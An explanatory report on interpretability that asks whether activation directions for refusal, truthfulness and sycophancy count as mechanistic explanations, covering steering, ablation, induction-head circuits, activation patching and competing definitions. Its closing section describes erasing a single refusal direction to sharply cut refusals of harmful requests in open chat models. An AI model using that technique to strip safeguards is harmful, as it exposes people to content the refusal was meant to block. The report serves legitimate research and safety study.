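# Do Directions for Refusal, Truth and Sycophancy Count as Mechanistic Interpretability?

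## What are directions and circuits, and why were they set against each other?

A direction is a fixed vector in the space of a language model's internal activations that researchers take to stand for a concept or behaviour. A circuit is a set of the model's parts, and the connections between them, that produces a behaviour. Both ideas belong to interpretability, the study of what neural networks compute internally and how this leads to their outputs. Since 2023, researchers have found single directions that track or change three behaviours that matter for AI safety: refusal (declining a request), truthfulness, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They disagree about whether such a finding counts as mechanistic interpretability, the branch of the field that tries to reverse-engineer a network's computations.

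In this report, direction-finders are people who study behaviours through directions. Circuit researchers hold that an explanation must trace the computation through the model's parts. The names describe two ways of working, and the same person can use both.

### Activations and the residual stream

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for each token that could come next. Most current models are transformers, an architecture that dates from 2017 and consists of many stacked layers. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation. An activation has a few hundred numbers in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. It can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension for each number.

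A layer has two parts. Its attention heads, which run in parallel, move information from one token's position to another. Its multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, then transforms the information at each position separately. Neither part replaces the activation that comes in. Each computes something from it and adds the result, so that the activation after layer $\ell$ is

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

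where $h'_\ell$ is the sum once attention has made its contribution. The name for this running sum is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, a study of very small models at the AI company Anthropic, described it as a communication channel. The stream does no processing of its own. Every layer takes its input from the stream ("reads") and adds its output to it ("writes"), and whatever a layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it. At layer 15, then, the residual stream holds the contributions of fifteen sets of attention heads and fifteen MLPs, all added into one list of numbers. The list keeps no record of which part contributed what.

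Most numbers in the list don't stand for a single thing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of the field, reviews the evidence that single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. In the residual stream, the individual coordinates have no special standing. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space, rotate the matrices that interact with it to match, and get a model that behaves exactly as before. So if a concept has a simple location there, it probably lies along a direction that combines several coordinates.

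The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that concepts lie along directions. The strong form covers every concept a model represents, and the weak form covers only some. Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, find much better support for the weak form, and Barez and colleagues list a fair number of representations that are not linear. Work on refusal, truth and sycophancy needs only the weak form, as long as it covers those three concepts.

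### A direction worked out by hand

Take a toy model whose activations have just two numbers, and suppose a researcher wants a direction for whether a film review is positive. She runs reviews through the model and notes the activation at one layer, at the last token. Two positive reviews give (2.5, 0) and (3.5, 2), which average (3, 1). Two negative ones give (0.5, 2) and (1.5, 0), which average (1, 1). Subtracting the negative average from the positive gives

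$$(3, 1) - (1, 1) = (2, 0).$$

This is the difference in means, and it is her direction. The second number varies from review to review, perhaps with the length of the text, but it varies equally in both groups, so it cancels out.

She can now classify a new review by taking the dot product of its activation and the direction, which means multiplying them number by number and adding up the products. The positive average scores 3 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 6 and the negative average scores 2, so the halfway mark is 4. A review with activation (2.6, 5) scores 5.2, which is above 4, so she calls it positive. The 5 is larger than anything in her sample, but it doesn't affect the score because it is multiplied by 0.

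A simple classifier that reads a property off activations in this way is called a probe. Researchers often train probes instead of subtracting averages, commonly with logistic regression, which adjusts the weights to separate the labelled examples as well as possible. Those weights also form a direction, but it may differ from the one found by subtracting averages.

Steering uses the direction to change the model's behaviour. While the model processes a negative review with activation (1.2, 0.5), the researcher adds (2, 0) to get (3.2, 0.5), which is well inside the positive region. The later layers then work from the altered activation. If the model continues the review in a warmer tone, the direction has a causal effect on what it writes. In general, steering replaces the activation $h$ with $h + \alpha v$, where $v$ is the direction and $\alpha$ is the strength. Halving $\alpha$ in this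 example would give (2.2, 0.5), barely over the boundary, and a negative $\alpha$ would push a good review towards a bad one.

Ablation means removing something to test whether a behaviour depends on it. To ablate a direction, the researcher subtracts from each activation whatever part of it lies along that direction:

$$h - \frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}\, v.$$

For (2.6, 5), this gives (2.6, 5) − (2.6, 0) = (0, 5). Every review's first coordinate is now zero, so her probe can no longer distinguish good reviews from bad ones. If the model can't either, its output depended on that direction. Researchers also ablate whole components, for example by setting an attention head's output to zero.

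The calculation is only two averages and a subtraction, so it doesn't identify which part of the model produced the first number or which part uses it. The researcher would get (2, 0) whether one attention head in an early layer produced the number in response to words like "superb" or forty MLPs each added a little. The result would also be (2, 0) if the number counted exclamation marks and people who enjoy a film happened to use more of them.

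How later layers use the first number is just as unclear. Her probe would work equally well if they never used it. Successful steering shows that some later part of the model responds when she changes the number. But it doesn't show which part responds, or whether that same part uses the number on an ordinary review, when she leaves it unchanged.

### What a circuit adds

Elhage and colleagues compared their aim to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. In this picture, a model is a graph whose nodes are components, such as attention heads and MLPs, and whose edges carry one component's output to another's input. A circuit is a subgraph that produces some behaviour.

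The nodes can also be features, which are units of representation that correspond to a concept and affect behaviour. To find large numbers of features, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature it finds is usually a direction. A direction can therefore be a node in a circuit, so the two are not rivals by definition, although a direction on its own lacks the edges that a circuit has.

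The classic example of a circuit whose edges have been identified is the induction head, which Elhage and colleagues found in transformers with two layers of attention and no MLPs. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) then studied it in larger models in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. Given the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", a model with this circuit raises the probability of "sat". For any tokens A and B, if B followed A earlier in the text and A appears again, the circuit makes B more likely. Olsson and colleagues tested for this behaviour on repeated strings of random tokens, where no memorised phrase could help.

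An attention head computes a vector called a query at the current position and a vector called a key at each earlier position. The better a key matches the query, the more the head copies from that key's position. The circuit needs two heads in different layers.

1. A *previous-token head*, in the earlier layer, copies information about each token into the position right after it. The activation at "sat" now carries a trace of "cat".
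2. The *induction head* proper, in a later layer, computes a query at the second "cat" that matches keys with a trace of "cat" in them. The position of "sat" has such a key. The head copies "sat" from there, which makes it more likely as the next token.

Without the previous-token head, the key at "sat" would reflect only "sat", and the query from "cat" would have nothing to match. This is why a one-layer model cannot run this circuit.

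### How patching tests the account

The standard test of such an explanation is activation patching. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes it as overwriting some activations during one run of the model with activations saved from a run on a different input, then observing how the output changes. A beginner's example in *PatchLens* (2026) uses three runs. In the first, the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and the researcher saves its activations. In the second, it completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". In the third, the model gets the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher replaces the activation at one layer and one token with the one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", that activation carried the information that separates the two prompts. In practice, researchers repeat the swap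 across layers, positions and many pairs of prompts.

For the induction head, a clean prompt might be "The cat sat on the mat. The cat" and a corrupted one "The dog sat on the mat. The cat". The corrupted prompt has no earlier "cat", so the circuit has no match to find. Researchers can then copy the previous-token head's output at "sat" from the clean run into the corrupted run. The position of "sat" now contains information about "cat" again, even though the word before it is "dog". If the two-step account is right, "sat" should again become a likely next word, and the same swap with an unrelated head should have little effect. According to the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), repeating the swap across the model shows where the model stores the match and where it copies the following token.

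This kind of patch tests a node. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2023) tests edges by replacing activations only along chosen routes between components. It divides the explanation of induction into claims about the induction head's separate inputs: the key depends on the earlier layer only through the previous-token head, while the query and the copied content come directly from the tokens at the two positions. The claims are then scored. A score of 100% means that the model predicts every example exactly as well when only the claimed routes carry the real information, and 0% means that the claims do no better than assuming the induction heads don't matter. If an explanation of a behaviour consists only of a direction, it can't be tested this way because it includes no routes.

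*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports how removing previous-token heads affects induction. In Pythia 1B, a model with a billion parameters, removing eight of these heads cut accuracy on an artificial induction task from 4.05% to zero, while removing matched random heads left it at 4.40%. In OLMo 1B, accuracy fell from 1.00% to zero, compared with 2.20% when random heads were removed. In a third model, OLMoE, it fell from 4.80% to 0.30%, but removing random heads also cut it to 1.30%, so the comparison is weaker. Some of the heads removed from OLMo 1B and OLMoE were also among those the study had identified as induction heads, so only Pythia 1B shows the effect of removing the first step alone. All three models had very low accuracy to begin with, and OLMo 1B's fell by only one percentage point. The Pythia result still fits the two-step account, which predicts that disabling the first step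 disables the second.

*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a cleaner result on the induction heads themselves. When every induction head was set to zero, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted artificial sequences no better than chance. A model with 3 billion did much worse than before but stayed above chance. Removing an equal number of other heads made little or no difference.

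None of these tests is conclusive by itself. A patch can succeed even if the patched activation is only one of several causes of the behaviour, and it can fail even if the activation matters. Ablation can mislead too. When Olsson and colleagues removed heads one at a time, most removals appeared to improve the model's ability to learn from its context. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* attributes the higher score to worse ordinary prediction, which left more tokens for the context to help with. *From Approximation to Emergence* therefore calls for combined evidence that patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit preserves it, and the effect carries over to new examples.

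Circuit researchers also measure faithfulness, the share of the full model's effect that a circuit reproduces on its own. Barez and colleagues put the usual figure at 60–80% of the variation in behaviour. Even the explanation based on induction heads is complete only for small models. Olsson and colleagues presented evidence that these heads account for most learning from context. They rated that evidence strong and causal for small attention-only models, but medium and correlational for large ones.

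Induction is also one of the easiest behaviours to find a circuit for, because it comes down to a single next token with an obvious right answer. Refusal and sycophancy extend over whole replies and depend on what the request means. Most methods for finding circuits trace the computation behind one token, and Barez and colleagues list behaviours that span many tokens among the open problems. So in 2023, a researcher who wanted to understand honesty in a chatbot had little to gain from waiting for someone to find the circuit for it.

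### The 2023 paper on representation engineering

In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) gave the approach its name and a standard procedure. Steering predates the paper, which cites several earlier experiments with it. The group, led from the Center for AI Safety and Carnegie Mellon University, contrasted the approach with mechanistic interpretability, which they described as working "bottom-up", from neurons and circuits towards behaviour. Representation engineering works "top-down": it starts from a concept such as honesty, looks for its representation across the whole population of neurons, and leaves the lower-level machinery aside.

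Zou and colleagues took the contrast from neuroscience, where David Barack and John Krakauer had distinguished two views of cognition in 2021. On the Sherringtonian view, cognition results from connections between individual neurons in circuits. On the Hopfieldian view, it results from patterns of activity across large populations of neurons, which form spaces that researchers can study in their own right. Zou and colleagues placed mechanistic interpretability on the Sherringtonian side. They wrote that this view had explained simple mechanisms well but more complex phenomena less well, and they expected the same of circuits in language models.

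The analogy helps show what they wanted to study, but it is less convincing as an argument. Researchers can inspect every weight and activation in an open language model, while nobody can record every neuron and connection in a living brain.

The paper, the best-known early statement of the programme for finding directions, used the word "mechanistic" for the bottom-up approach rather than its own. An appendix table associates the bottom-up approach with "mechanistic explanations" and the top-down one with "functional explanations". The paper also states that representation engineering is "not applied mechanistic interpretability, just as biology is not applied chemistry". Zou and colleagues allowed for overlap between the two approaches and wanted research on both, although they doubted that circuits could ever fully explain a network.

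The method has two steps, *reading* and *control*. Reading is a more elaborate version of the film-review example. For a concept such as happiness, researchers insert varied texts into a template that asks the model to consider the amount of happiness in each one. For a behaviour such as honesty, they give the model the same material under two instructions, one to be honest and one to be dishonest. They collect the activations, pair them up and take the difference within each pair. Instead of averaging these differences, they typically apply principal component analysis, which finds the axis along which a set of vectors varies most. That axis is the "reading vector", and 5 to 128 examples are usually enough to find it. The dot product of the reading vector and a new activation gives a score for the concept.

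Control is steering with some variations. One can add or subtract the vector, add it only in the direction the activation already leans, or project it out. Zou and colleagues also tried "contrast vectors", computed separately for each input, and a light form of fine-tuning that trains the model towards the shifted activations.

They applied these methods to truthfulness and honesty, the utility of outcomes, morality, power-seeking, probability and risk, emotion, compliance with harmful requests, social bias, editing single facts, and detecting memorised text. This breadth was part of their argument, because nobody had found circuits for most of these topics.

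Their headline result was on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. In the multiple-choice version they used, the model's answer is the option it assigns the highest probability. LLaMA-2-Chat-13B, an open model from Meta, scored 35.9%, and prompting it to be more truthful did not help. Zou and colleagues ran each input twice, once with an instruction to answer truthfully and once with an instruction to answer untruthfully. They took the difference between the resulting activations and added it back in while the model processed the question. Accuracy rose to 54.0%, the best result on the test at the time.

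| Method, LLaMA-2-Chat-13B | TruthfulQA accuracy |
|---|---|
| No intervention | 35.9% |
| Variant of an earlier steering method | 38.8% |
| Fixed reading vector | 42.4% |
| Fine-tuning towards shifted activations | 47.5% |
| Contrast vector, new for each input | 54.0% |

The 18.1 points came from the contrast vector, which is not a single direction because it changes with every question. It also needs more than three times the computation. The fixed reading vector, which is a direction in the sense of the film-review example, gained 6.5 points. That effect is real but much smaller than the figure in the paper's introduction, and the model tested is now three years old.

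Zou and colleagues also used five methods to build directions for utility, meaning how good or bad a described situation is, from the activations of the same model. They compared how well each direction detected the concept and how well it steered the model. The difference in means did best across the tests as a whole. Logistic regression gave the most accurate probe, but adding or subtracting its direction hardly changed the model's behaviour. They concluded that accuracy alone establishes only a correlation, and recommended also stimulating the direction, removing it, and restoring it after removal. Circuit researchers use the same general kind of intervention on heads, but these tests don't identify which heads or MLPs write or read the direction.

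Research on representation engineering grew quickly. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 130 papers, over 100 of them from the preceding year. It defines the field as manipulating a model's representations in order to control its behaviour, with identifying a concept as a step towards that goal. Zou and colleagues had earlier presented reading representations as a way to understand models in its own right, in a paper whose citation later became a subject of dispute.

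Researchers who study directions can change how a model behaves by adding one vector to its residual stream, and many of them regard this as insight into the model, whether or not they call it mechanistic. Circuit researchers answer that the vector is only a way to control the behaviour, which has no mechanistic explanation until someone finds the parts of the model that write the vector and the parts that read it.

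## What must an explanation contain to be called mechanistic?

The field has several definitions of "mechanistic", and circuit researchers who want to know which parts of a model write and read a vector are relying on one of them. The definitions differ on how much a researcher must know about a model's internals, and on whether she must change something there and observe the result. The same finding about refusal or truth can therefore qualify under one definition but not another.

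### Four uses of one word

Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" and first used it publicly in 2020, in a series of posts by OpenAI researchers about image classifiers. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) reports that he wanted to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that most affect a classifier's answer. Many researchers had begun to distrust those methods. Olah was not contrasting circuits with directions, so the term's origin doesn't settle whether work on directions counts as mechanistic.

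Saphra and Wiegreffe found four uses of the term "mechanistic interpretability". In the *narrow technical* sense, it means understanding a network through its causal mechanisms, which are functions that turn some variables, the causes, into others, the effects. Research qualifies if it discovers such functions among the network's intermediate representations and they explain at least part of how the input becomes the output. Testing a model only from the outside doesn't qualify, because it ignores the intermediate representations. Describing how representations are arranged, or correlating activations with certain inputs and outputs, doesn't qualify either, because neither establishes a cause.

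The *broad technical* sense covers any research that describes a model's internals, whether activations or weights. Saphra and Wiegreffe think the term may have inevitably drifted towards this sense, because nobody can reverse-engineer a network without first inspecting it. They observe that current work called mechanistic interpretability rarely mentions causality.

The other two senses are cultural. In the *narrow cultural* sense, the term covers any work from the community that formed around Olah's circuits work and AI safety. Saphra and Wiegreffe classify papers in this sense by the lead authors' background. A paper counts if its lead authors entered the field through that community, but not if they have close ties to the older interpretability community in computational linguistics, even if the method is the same. In the *broad cultural* sense, the term covers all interpretability research.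 The field's funding and social ties have encouraged this usage.

Saphra and Wiegreffe include the best-known papers on directions for refusal and truth in the work of the mechanistic community. Those papers are therefore mechanistic interpretability in the narrow cultural sense, which depends on who wrote them and not on how well they explain refusal or truth.

### The demand for a complete path

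Some causality researchers want a stricter definition than any of these four. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that it requires an explanation to give a complete causal path from the model's input, through its intermediate representations, to its output. Even the induction-head explanation doesn't meet this requirement. Given "ABABA", it covers how the model finds the token that followed an earlier "A", but not how the model recognises a repeating two-token pattern, or how attending to the earlier "B" leads it to predict "B". The definition excludes most early work in the field, and few researchers have adopted it.

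Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) make nearly the same demand in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They accept an explanation as mechanistic only if it is model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

A *model-level* explanation is about the network itself, which turns a prompt into probabilities for the next token. A chatbot is a larger system that also includes a rule for choosing tokens and perhaps a search tool. An explanation of the chatbot's answer based on the reasoning it wrote out beforehand is system-level. Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that this condition reflects the field's history and that a causal explanation of a whole system is conceivable.

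An explanation is *ontic* if the things it refers to exist. For example, someone might explain that a pen fell off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle and the bottle pushed the pen. This explanation has causal steps, but it isn't ontic because the aether doesn't exist. In a network, the features in an ontic explanation would have to be variables the network computes with, rather than a convenient summary.

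A *causal-mechanistic* explanation goes step by step from cause to effect "without any unexplained gaps". "The cube is heavy because it is made of tungsten atoms" refers to real things but gives no steps. "The rod expanded because metals expand when heated" cites a general law. It becomes causal-mechanistic if we add that the heated atoms vibrate harder, which pushes them further apart and lengthens the rod.

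An explanation is *falsifiable* if some possible observation would show it to be wrong. For example, a researcher can test the claim that a certain attention head copies the next token by removing the head and seeing whether the copying stops. It is hard to think of an experiment that would refute the vaguer claim that the model represents honesty somewhere, in some form.

These conditions also change what counts as a faithful explanation. Researchers usually measure a circuit's faithfulness by comparing its outputs with the model's. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this behavioural faithfulness and also ask for explanatory faithfulness, which requires the values an explanation predicts at each layer to closely match the model's activations there. If two programs sort a list equally well by different steps, a description of one is behaviourally but not explanatorily faithful to the other. As an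 example of explanatory faithfulness, they give an account of how a small network learned to do modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock.

By this standard, concept-based interpretability, which looks for human concepts in a model's activations, is not mechanistic. Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not mean this as a value judgement, and they expect such work to be useful, including as an input to mechanistic research.

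Taken literally, the ban on gaps would rule out every explanation except a full list of the multiplications and additions the network performs on a given input. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that such a list amounts to a formal proof that the network gives its output for that input, but that it is usually too long and unilluminating to be a good explanation. They also endorse the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that one can only interpret a network "at a given scale of precision". A gap must therefore mean a missing step at the chosen level of detail. This condition is easier to meet, but an account that consists of one direction still fails it, because it has no steps at any level.

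### Definitions that let directions in

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review with 29 authors, defines the field as the study of the mechanisms behind generalisation, meaning how a model solves a whole class of problems rather than why it gave one particular answer. The definition includes both reverse engineering and concept-based interpretability. In reverse engineering, researchers start from the network's parts and try to work out the role of each. In concept-based interpretability, they start from a role, such as representing honesty, and look for the part that fills it. The researcher with the film reviews was doing concept-based interpretability.

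In their review, Sharkey and colleagues count probes and representation subspaces among recent work in mechanistic interpretability. One of their examples is the paper by Zou and colleagues, who had themselves placed representation engineering outside the field. But because a probe detects just a correlation, Sharkey and colleagues recommend using probes only to generate hypotheses to test by other means. They also note that the search for a circuit begins with a concept-based step, in which a human chooses the task and the examples that belong to it.

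Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, propose a definition that sounds more demanding, in which mechanistic interpretability studies a network's inner computations and translates them into "human-understandable algorithms". A direction is not an algorithm, but their definition describes the field's goal, and work can belong to the field without reaching it. They acknowledge that most current research achieves only fragments of that goal. Their classification of the field also includes methods that only observe a network, and they note that researchers now often class probing as mechanistic, although it is older than the field.

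Barez and colleagues require mechanistic work to engage with the model's internals and to make causal claims supported by interventions such as ablation, patching or steering. Probing alone meets only the first criterion, and they state that it is not mechanistic interpretability under their definition. It can become mechanistic once researchers test the direction the probe found and use it to intervene. Stella Biderman and Mor Geva co-wrote both this survey and the 2025 review, which had counted probes as part of the field. The review is not presented as the view of every author, so neither has necessarily changed her mind, but the overlap suggests that the boundary is partly a choice of terms.

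Meeting both criteria does not make a finding a mechanistic explanation. Barez and colleagues treat successful steering as evidence of causal influence, which "should not, by itself, be taken as a mechanistic explanation". They say much the same about locating the layer or subspace whose activations a behaviour depends on. They write that researchers need a finer-grained analysis, such as circuit discovery, to learn how the behaviour arises.

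The survey applies "mechanistic" to a kind of research and, more strictly, to a kind of explanation. Some of the dispute over directions comes from confusing the two. A researcher who has found a direction and used it to steer a model is doing mechanistic interpretability, but she does not yet have a mechanistic explanation.

### Four findings under each definition

The film-review example can supply four findings to try the definitions on:

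- With a *bare probe*, the researcher can tell from the activations whether a review is positive.
- With a *steering vector*, she can add a direction and make the model continue a bad review more warmly.
- With a *direction tested both ways*, she has also removed it and seen the warmth disappear from the continuations of good reviews.
- With a *traced circuit*, she also knows which heads and MLPs write the direction and which ones read it, and she has tested those connections.

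In the table, "stated" means that the source gives the verdict itself, and "inferred" means that it follows from the source's definition.

| Definition | Bare probe | Steering vector | Direction tested both ways | Direction with traced circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saphra and Wiegreffe, narrow technical | No (stated) | Unclear (inferred) | Unclear (inferred) | Yes (inferred) |
| Saphra and Wiegreffe, broad technical or broad cultural | Yes (inferred) | Yes (inferred) | Yes (inferred) | Yes (inferred) |
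| Saphra and Wiegreffe, narrow cultural | Depends on the authors (stated) | Depends on the authors (stated) | Depends on the authors (stated) | Depends on the authors (stated) |
| Complete path from input to output | No (inferred) | No (inferred) | No (inferred) | Only if the circuit covers the whole path (inferred) |
| Ayonrinde and Jaburi | No (inferred) | No (inferred) | No (inferred) | Yes, if no step is missing (inferred) |
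| Sharkey and colleagues | Yes, as a source of hypotheses (stated) | Yes (inferred) | Yes (inferred) | Yes (stated) |
| Barez and colleagues, as research | No (stated) | Yes (stated) | Yes (stated) | Yes (stated) |
| Barez and colleagues, as an explanation | No (stated) | No (stated) | No (inferred) | Yes, if it passes causal tests (inferred) |

Ayonrinde and Jaburi exclude concept-based interpretability as a whole and don't discuss the four findings individually, so the entries in their row are inferences.

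The verdicts for a steering vector and for a direction tested both ways are the same in every row. None of the definitions gives a researcher credit for removing a direction as well as adding it, although the two tests reveal different things. A set of criteria from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt, does register the difference. Harding's criteria determine when a pattern of activations represents a property:

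1. *Information*: the pattern correlates with the property well enough for a probe to read it.
2. *Use*: if one removes the information, the model gets worse at tasks that need it.
3. *Misrepresentation*: if one inserts the information where it doesn't belong, the model treats the input as though it had the property.

A probe tests whether the model's activations contain information about a property, ablation tests whether the model uses that information, and adding the direction is one way to test whether the model can misrepresent the property. If a direction passes all three tests, there is good reason to think it is one of the model's own representations. Adding a vector is not enough evidence by itself, because the model may not use that vector without intervention. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe the ideal explanation of a network as computations over representations. A direction that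 passes these tests supplies a representation but not the computations.

Barez and colleagues give scores for two related properties. Let $M$ be the model's score on some behaviour and $S$ the set of parts under study. Then

$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{M(\text{with } S \text{ ablated})}{M(\text{full model})}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{M(\text{with only } S \text{ active})}{M(\text{full model})}.$$

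"Only $S$ active" means that the researcher replaces the activations of everything outside $S$ with reference values, such as averages. Suppose the film-review model continues 80 out of 100 good reviews warmly, and only 20 after the researcher ablates her direction. The necessity score is 1 − 20/80 = 0.75. She then adds the direction to 100 bad reviews and gets 70 warm continuations. The rest of the model was still running normally during that test, so it doesn't measure sufficiency. To measure that, she would have to replace the activations of everything except the direction. The model would then probably lose the information about the film, the plot and the grammar, and write few warm sentences or none. One direction can therefore be largely necessary for a behaviour and very effective at producing it, yet have a sufficiency score near zero. Circuit researchers want a circuit to score high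 on both necessity and sufficiency.

### A variable and the functions around it

The last two columns of the table differ because finding a variable that matters is not the same as finding the function that computes it or the function that uses it. Let $x$ be the text of a review, $z$ the position of the model's activation along the direction, and $y$ the model's continuation. Then

$$z = f(x), \qquad y = g(z, x).$$

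The function $f$ is whatever the earlier layers do to produce $z$ from the text, and $g$ is whatever the later layers do with $z$. The text is also an input to $g$ because the rest of the residual stream carries information about the review.

A probe compares $z$ with a label. Steering compares $g(z + a, x)$ with $g(z, x)$, where $a$ is the size of the push, and ablation compares $g(0, x)$ with $g(z, x)$. If steering or ablation changes the output, $z$ is a causal variable. But neither experiment reveals anything about $f$, which normally produces $z$, because the researcher sets or shifts $z$ by hand. Both are behavioural tests of the later layers, $g$, because the researcher only feeds in values and observes the output. They show how strongly the continuation depends on $z$, but not the steps in between.

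This is also why two verdicts in the first row of the table are unclear. Suppose the researcher plots the warmth of the continuation against the strength of steering. The curve is a function from a cause to an effect, and it accounts for part of the route from input to output, so one could call it a causal mechanism in the narrow technical sense. But if the function must be explained by what the later layers do, the curve isn't enough. Saphra and Wiegreffe's wording permits either reading, although their example of a mechanistic explanation, the induction head, favours the stricter one.

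The difference matters for prediction. If $f$ counted exclamation marks instead of responding to praise, the model would probably misjudge a review that reads "A quiet masterpiece." A researcher who had traced $f$ could predict that mistake, but with only the direction, she would discover it only if she happened to test such a review. Barez and colleagues argue more generally that showing that an intervention changes a behaviour is a much weaker claim than identifying the mechanism.

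Philosophers of science define mechanisms in a way that supports this distinction. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka quote William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen, who define a mechanism as a structure that performs a function through its parts, their operations and their organisation. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar definition, in which entities and activities are organised so that they produce the phenomenon. A direction could be one of the parts, but it is not an operation, and organisation requires more than one part.

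Researchers who study directions can answer that circuit researchers are insisting on one level of description. A biologist can explain a reflex by describing which neurons fire, without describing the ion channels that make them fire. Williams and colleagues argue that mechanisms are nested inside other mechanisms, that no level is uniquely mechanistic, and that lower levels are no more real than higher ones. If they are right, the absence of attention heads from an explanation is not enough reason to reject it.

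A direction on its own is not a mechanism, because a mechanism at any level needs at least two parts and an account of how one acts on the other. Suppose a researcher finds one direction for "this text contains praise" and another for "the reviewer liked the film". She shows that changing the first changes the second, that changing the second changes the continuation, and that holding the second fixed blocks the first direction's effect on the continuation. She would then have a simple mechanism at the level of concepts, even without identifying any heads or MLPs. Saphra and Wiegreffe point to causal abstraction as a basis for accepting such accounts as mechanistic. Causal abstraction is a theory of when a high-level causal model is a faithful simplification of a more detailed one.

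Researchers who find directions could also give up the word "mechanistic" and keep the word "explanation". Williams and colleagues note that some critics of mechanistic explanation in neuroscience and psychology prefer causal explanations based on interventions, which don't require a mechanism, and that much of this debate depends on how broadly one defines a mechanism. They cite the philosopher James Woodward in this discussion, while Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite an earlier book of his for the causal-mechanistic kind of explanation. If causal explanations don't need mechanisms, a direction tested both ways does explain something, because the researcher learns how the continuation would have differed if $z$ had been different, though not why $z$ had the value it did.

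## What does the refusal direction explain about refusal?

Refusal is the best-known case in which researchers have both added and removed a direction. The team that found the refusal direction had first looked for a circuit, and openly acknowledged how much their result left unexplained.

### The search for a refusal circuit

In *Refusal mechanisms*, a post from December 2023, Andy Arditi and Oscar Obeso tried to work out how Meta's chat model Llama-2-7B-Chat refuses requests. They wrote 32 instructions of the form "Tell me how to make a pie", half naming something harmful and half something harmless. They scored refusal by how much more likely the model was to begin its reply with "Sorry" than with "Sure". Then they copied activations from runs on harmful instructions into runs on harmless ones, and looked for those that made the model refuse.

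The search led to six attention heads in layers 5 to 10, acting at one of the marker tokens that separate the user's message from the reply. When Arditi and Obeso copied over only these heads' outputs, the model agreed to help with a pie but warned that it couldn't give a recipe with illegal ingredients. When they doubled the heads' contribution, it refused, and it also declined to explain how to make a teddy bear "or any other living being". The replies still named the right object, so the heads seemed to carry a separate signal that the request was harmful.

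However, Arditi reported in a comment on the post that the model still strongly refused harmful requests when the six heads were disabled or patched with their outputs from a harmless run. The heads were enough to cause a refusal but not necessary for one, so the model must have other pathways to refusal.

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) shifted from studying model components to studying features. They report that several kinds of patching had given them a rough outline of a circuit, but that they had struggled to learn much about refusal from it.

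In a footnote to their announcement of the result, Arditi and colleagues offered a guess, in retrospect, about why a circuit-style search had made little progress. They took refusal to be a product of fine-tuning alone. Fine-tuning is the further training that turns a base model, which only continues text, into a chatbot. Recent research suggested that it changes a model's weights rather little, and that it adjusts existing circuits or nudges activations towards certain regions instead of building new circuits.

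Later evidence on that premise is mixed. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, cite work from 2024 by Connor Kissane and colleagues, who found that base models already refuse a good deal and that refusal directions from chat models also work in them. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, found something closer to a fresh start in OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers also released snapshots from its training. The comparison was between the refusal direction of the finished chat model and the corresponding direction in its base model, and it used the cosine,

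$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert},$$

which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The cosine was 0.155. That is about twice the level that random directions with matching statistics rarely exceed (0.070), but far from 1, and it hardly moved across 13 snapshots from late in the base model's training.

So the direction in OLMo-3 is mostly new. This doesn't refute the footnote, because old attention heads could write a new direction. But if fine-tuning had adjusted only a few heads, patching should still have found them, so the footnote doesn't fully explain why it didn't. A simpler explanation is that many parts each contribute a little. In OLMo-3, Reblitz-Richardson needed 67 heads to account for 80% of the heads' measured contribution to the refusal signal, and the MLPs contributed as well.

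### One feature as a bottleneck

Arditi and colleagues hypothesized that many different harmful requests all produce the same intermediate feature in the residual stream. They proposed that this feature causes later layers to produce a refusal, whatever the request was about. If so, erasing the feature should leave the model unable to refuse, and adding it during a harmless request should make the model refuse.

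They computed their candidate for the feature as a difference in means, as in the film-review example, but used harmful and harmless instructions. They tested it in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Erasing the direction sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests, which is evidence that refusal normally depends on it.

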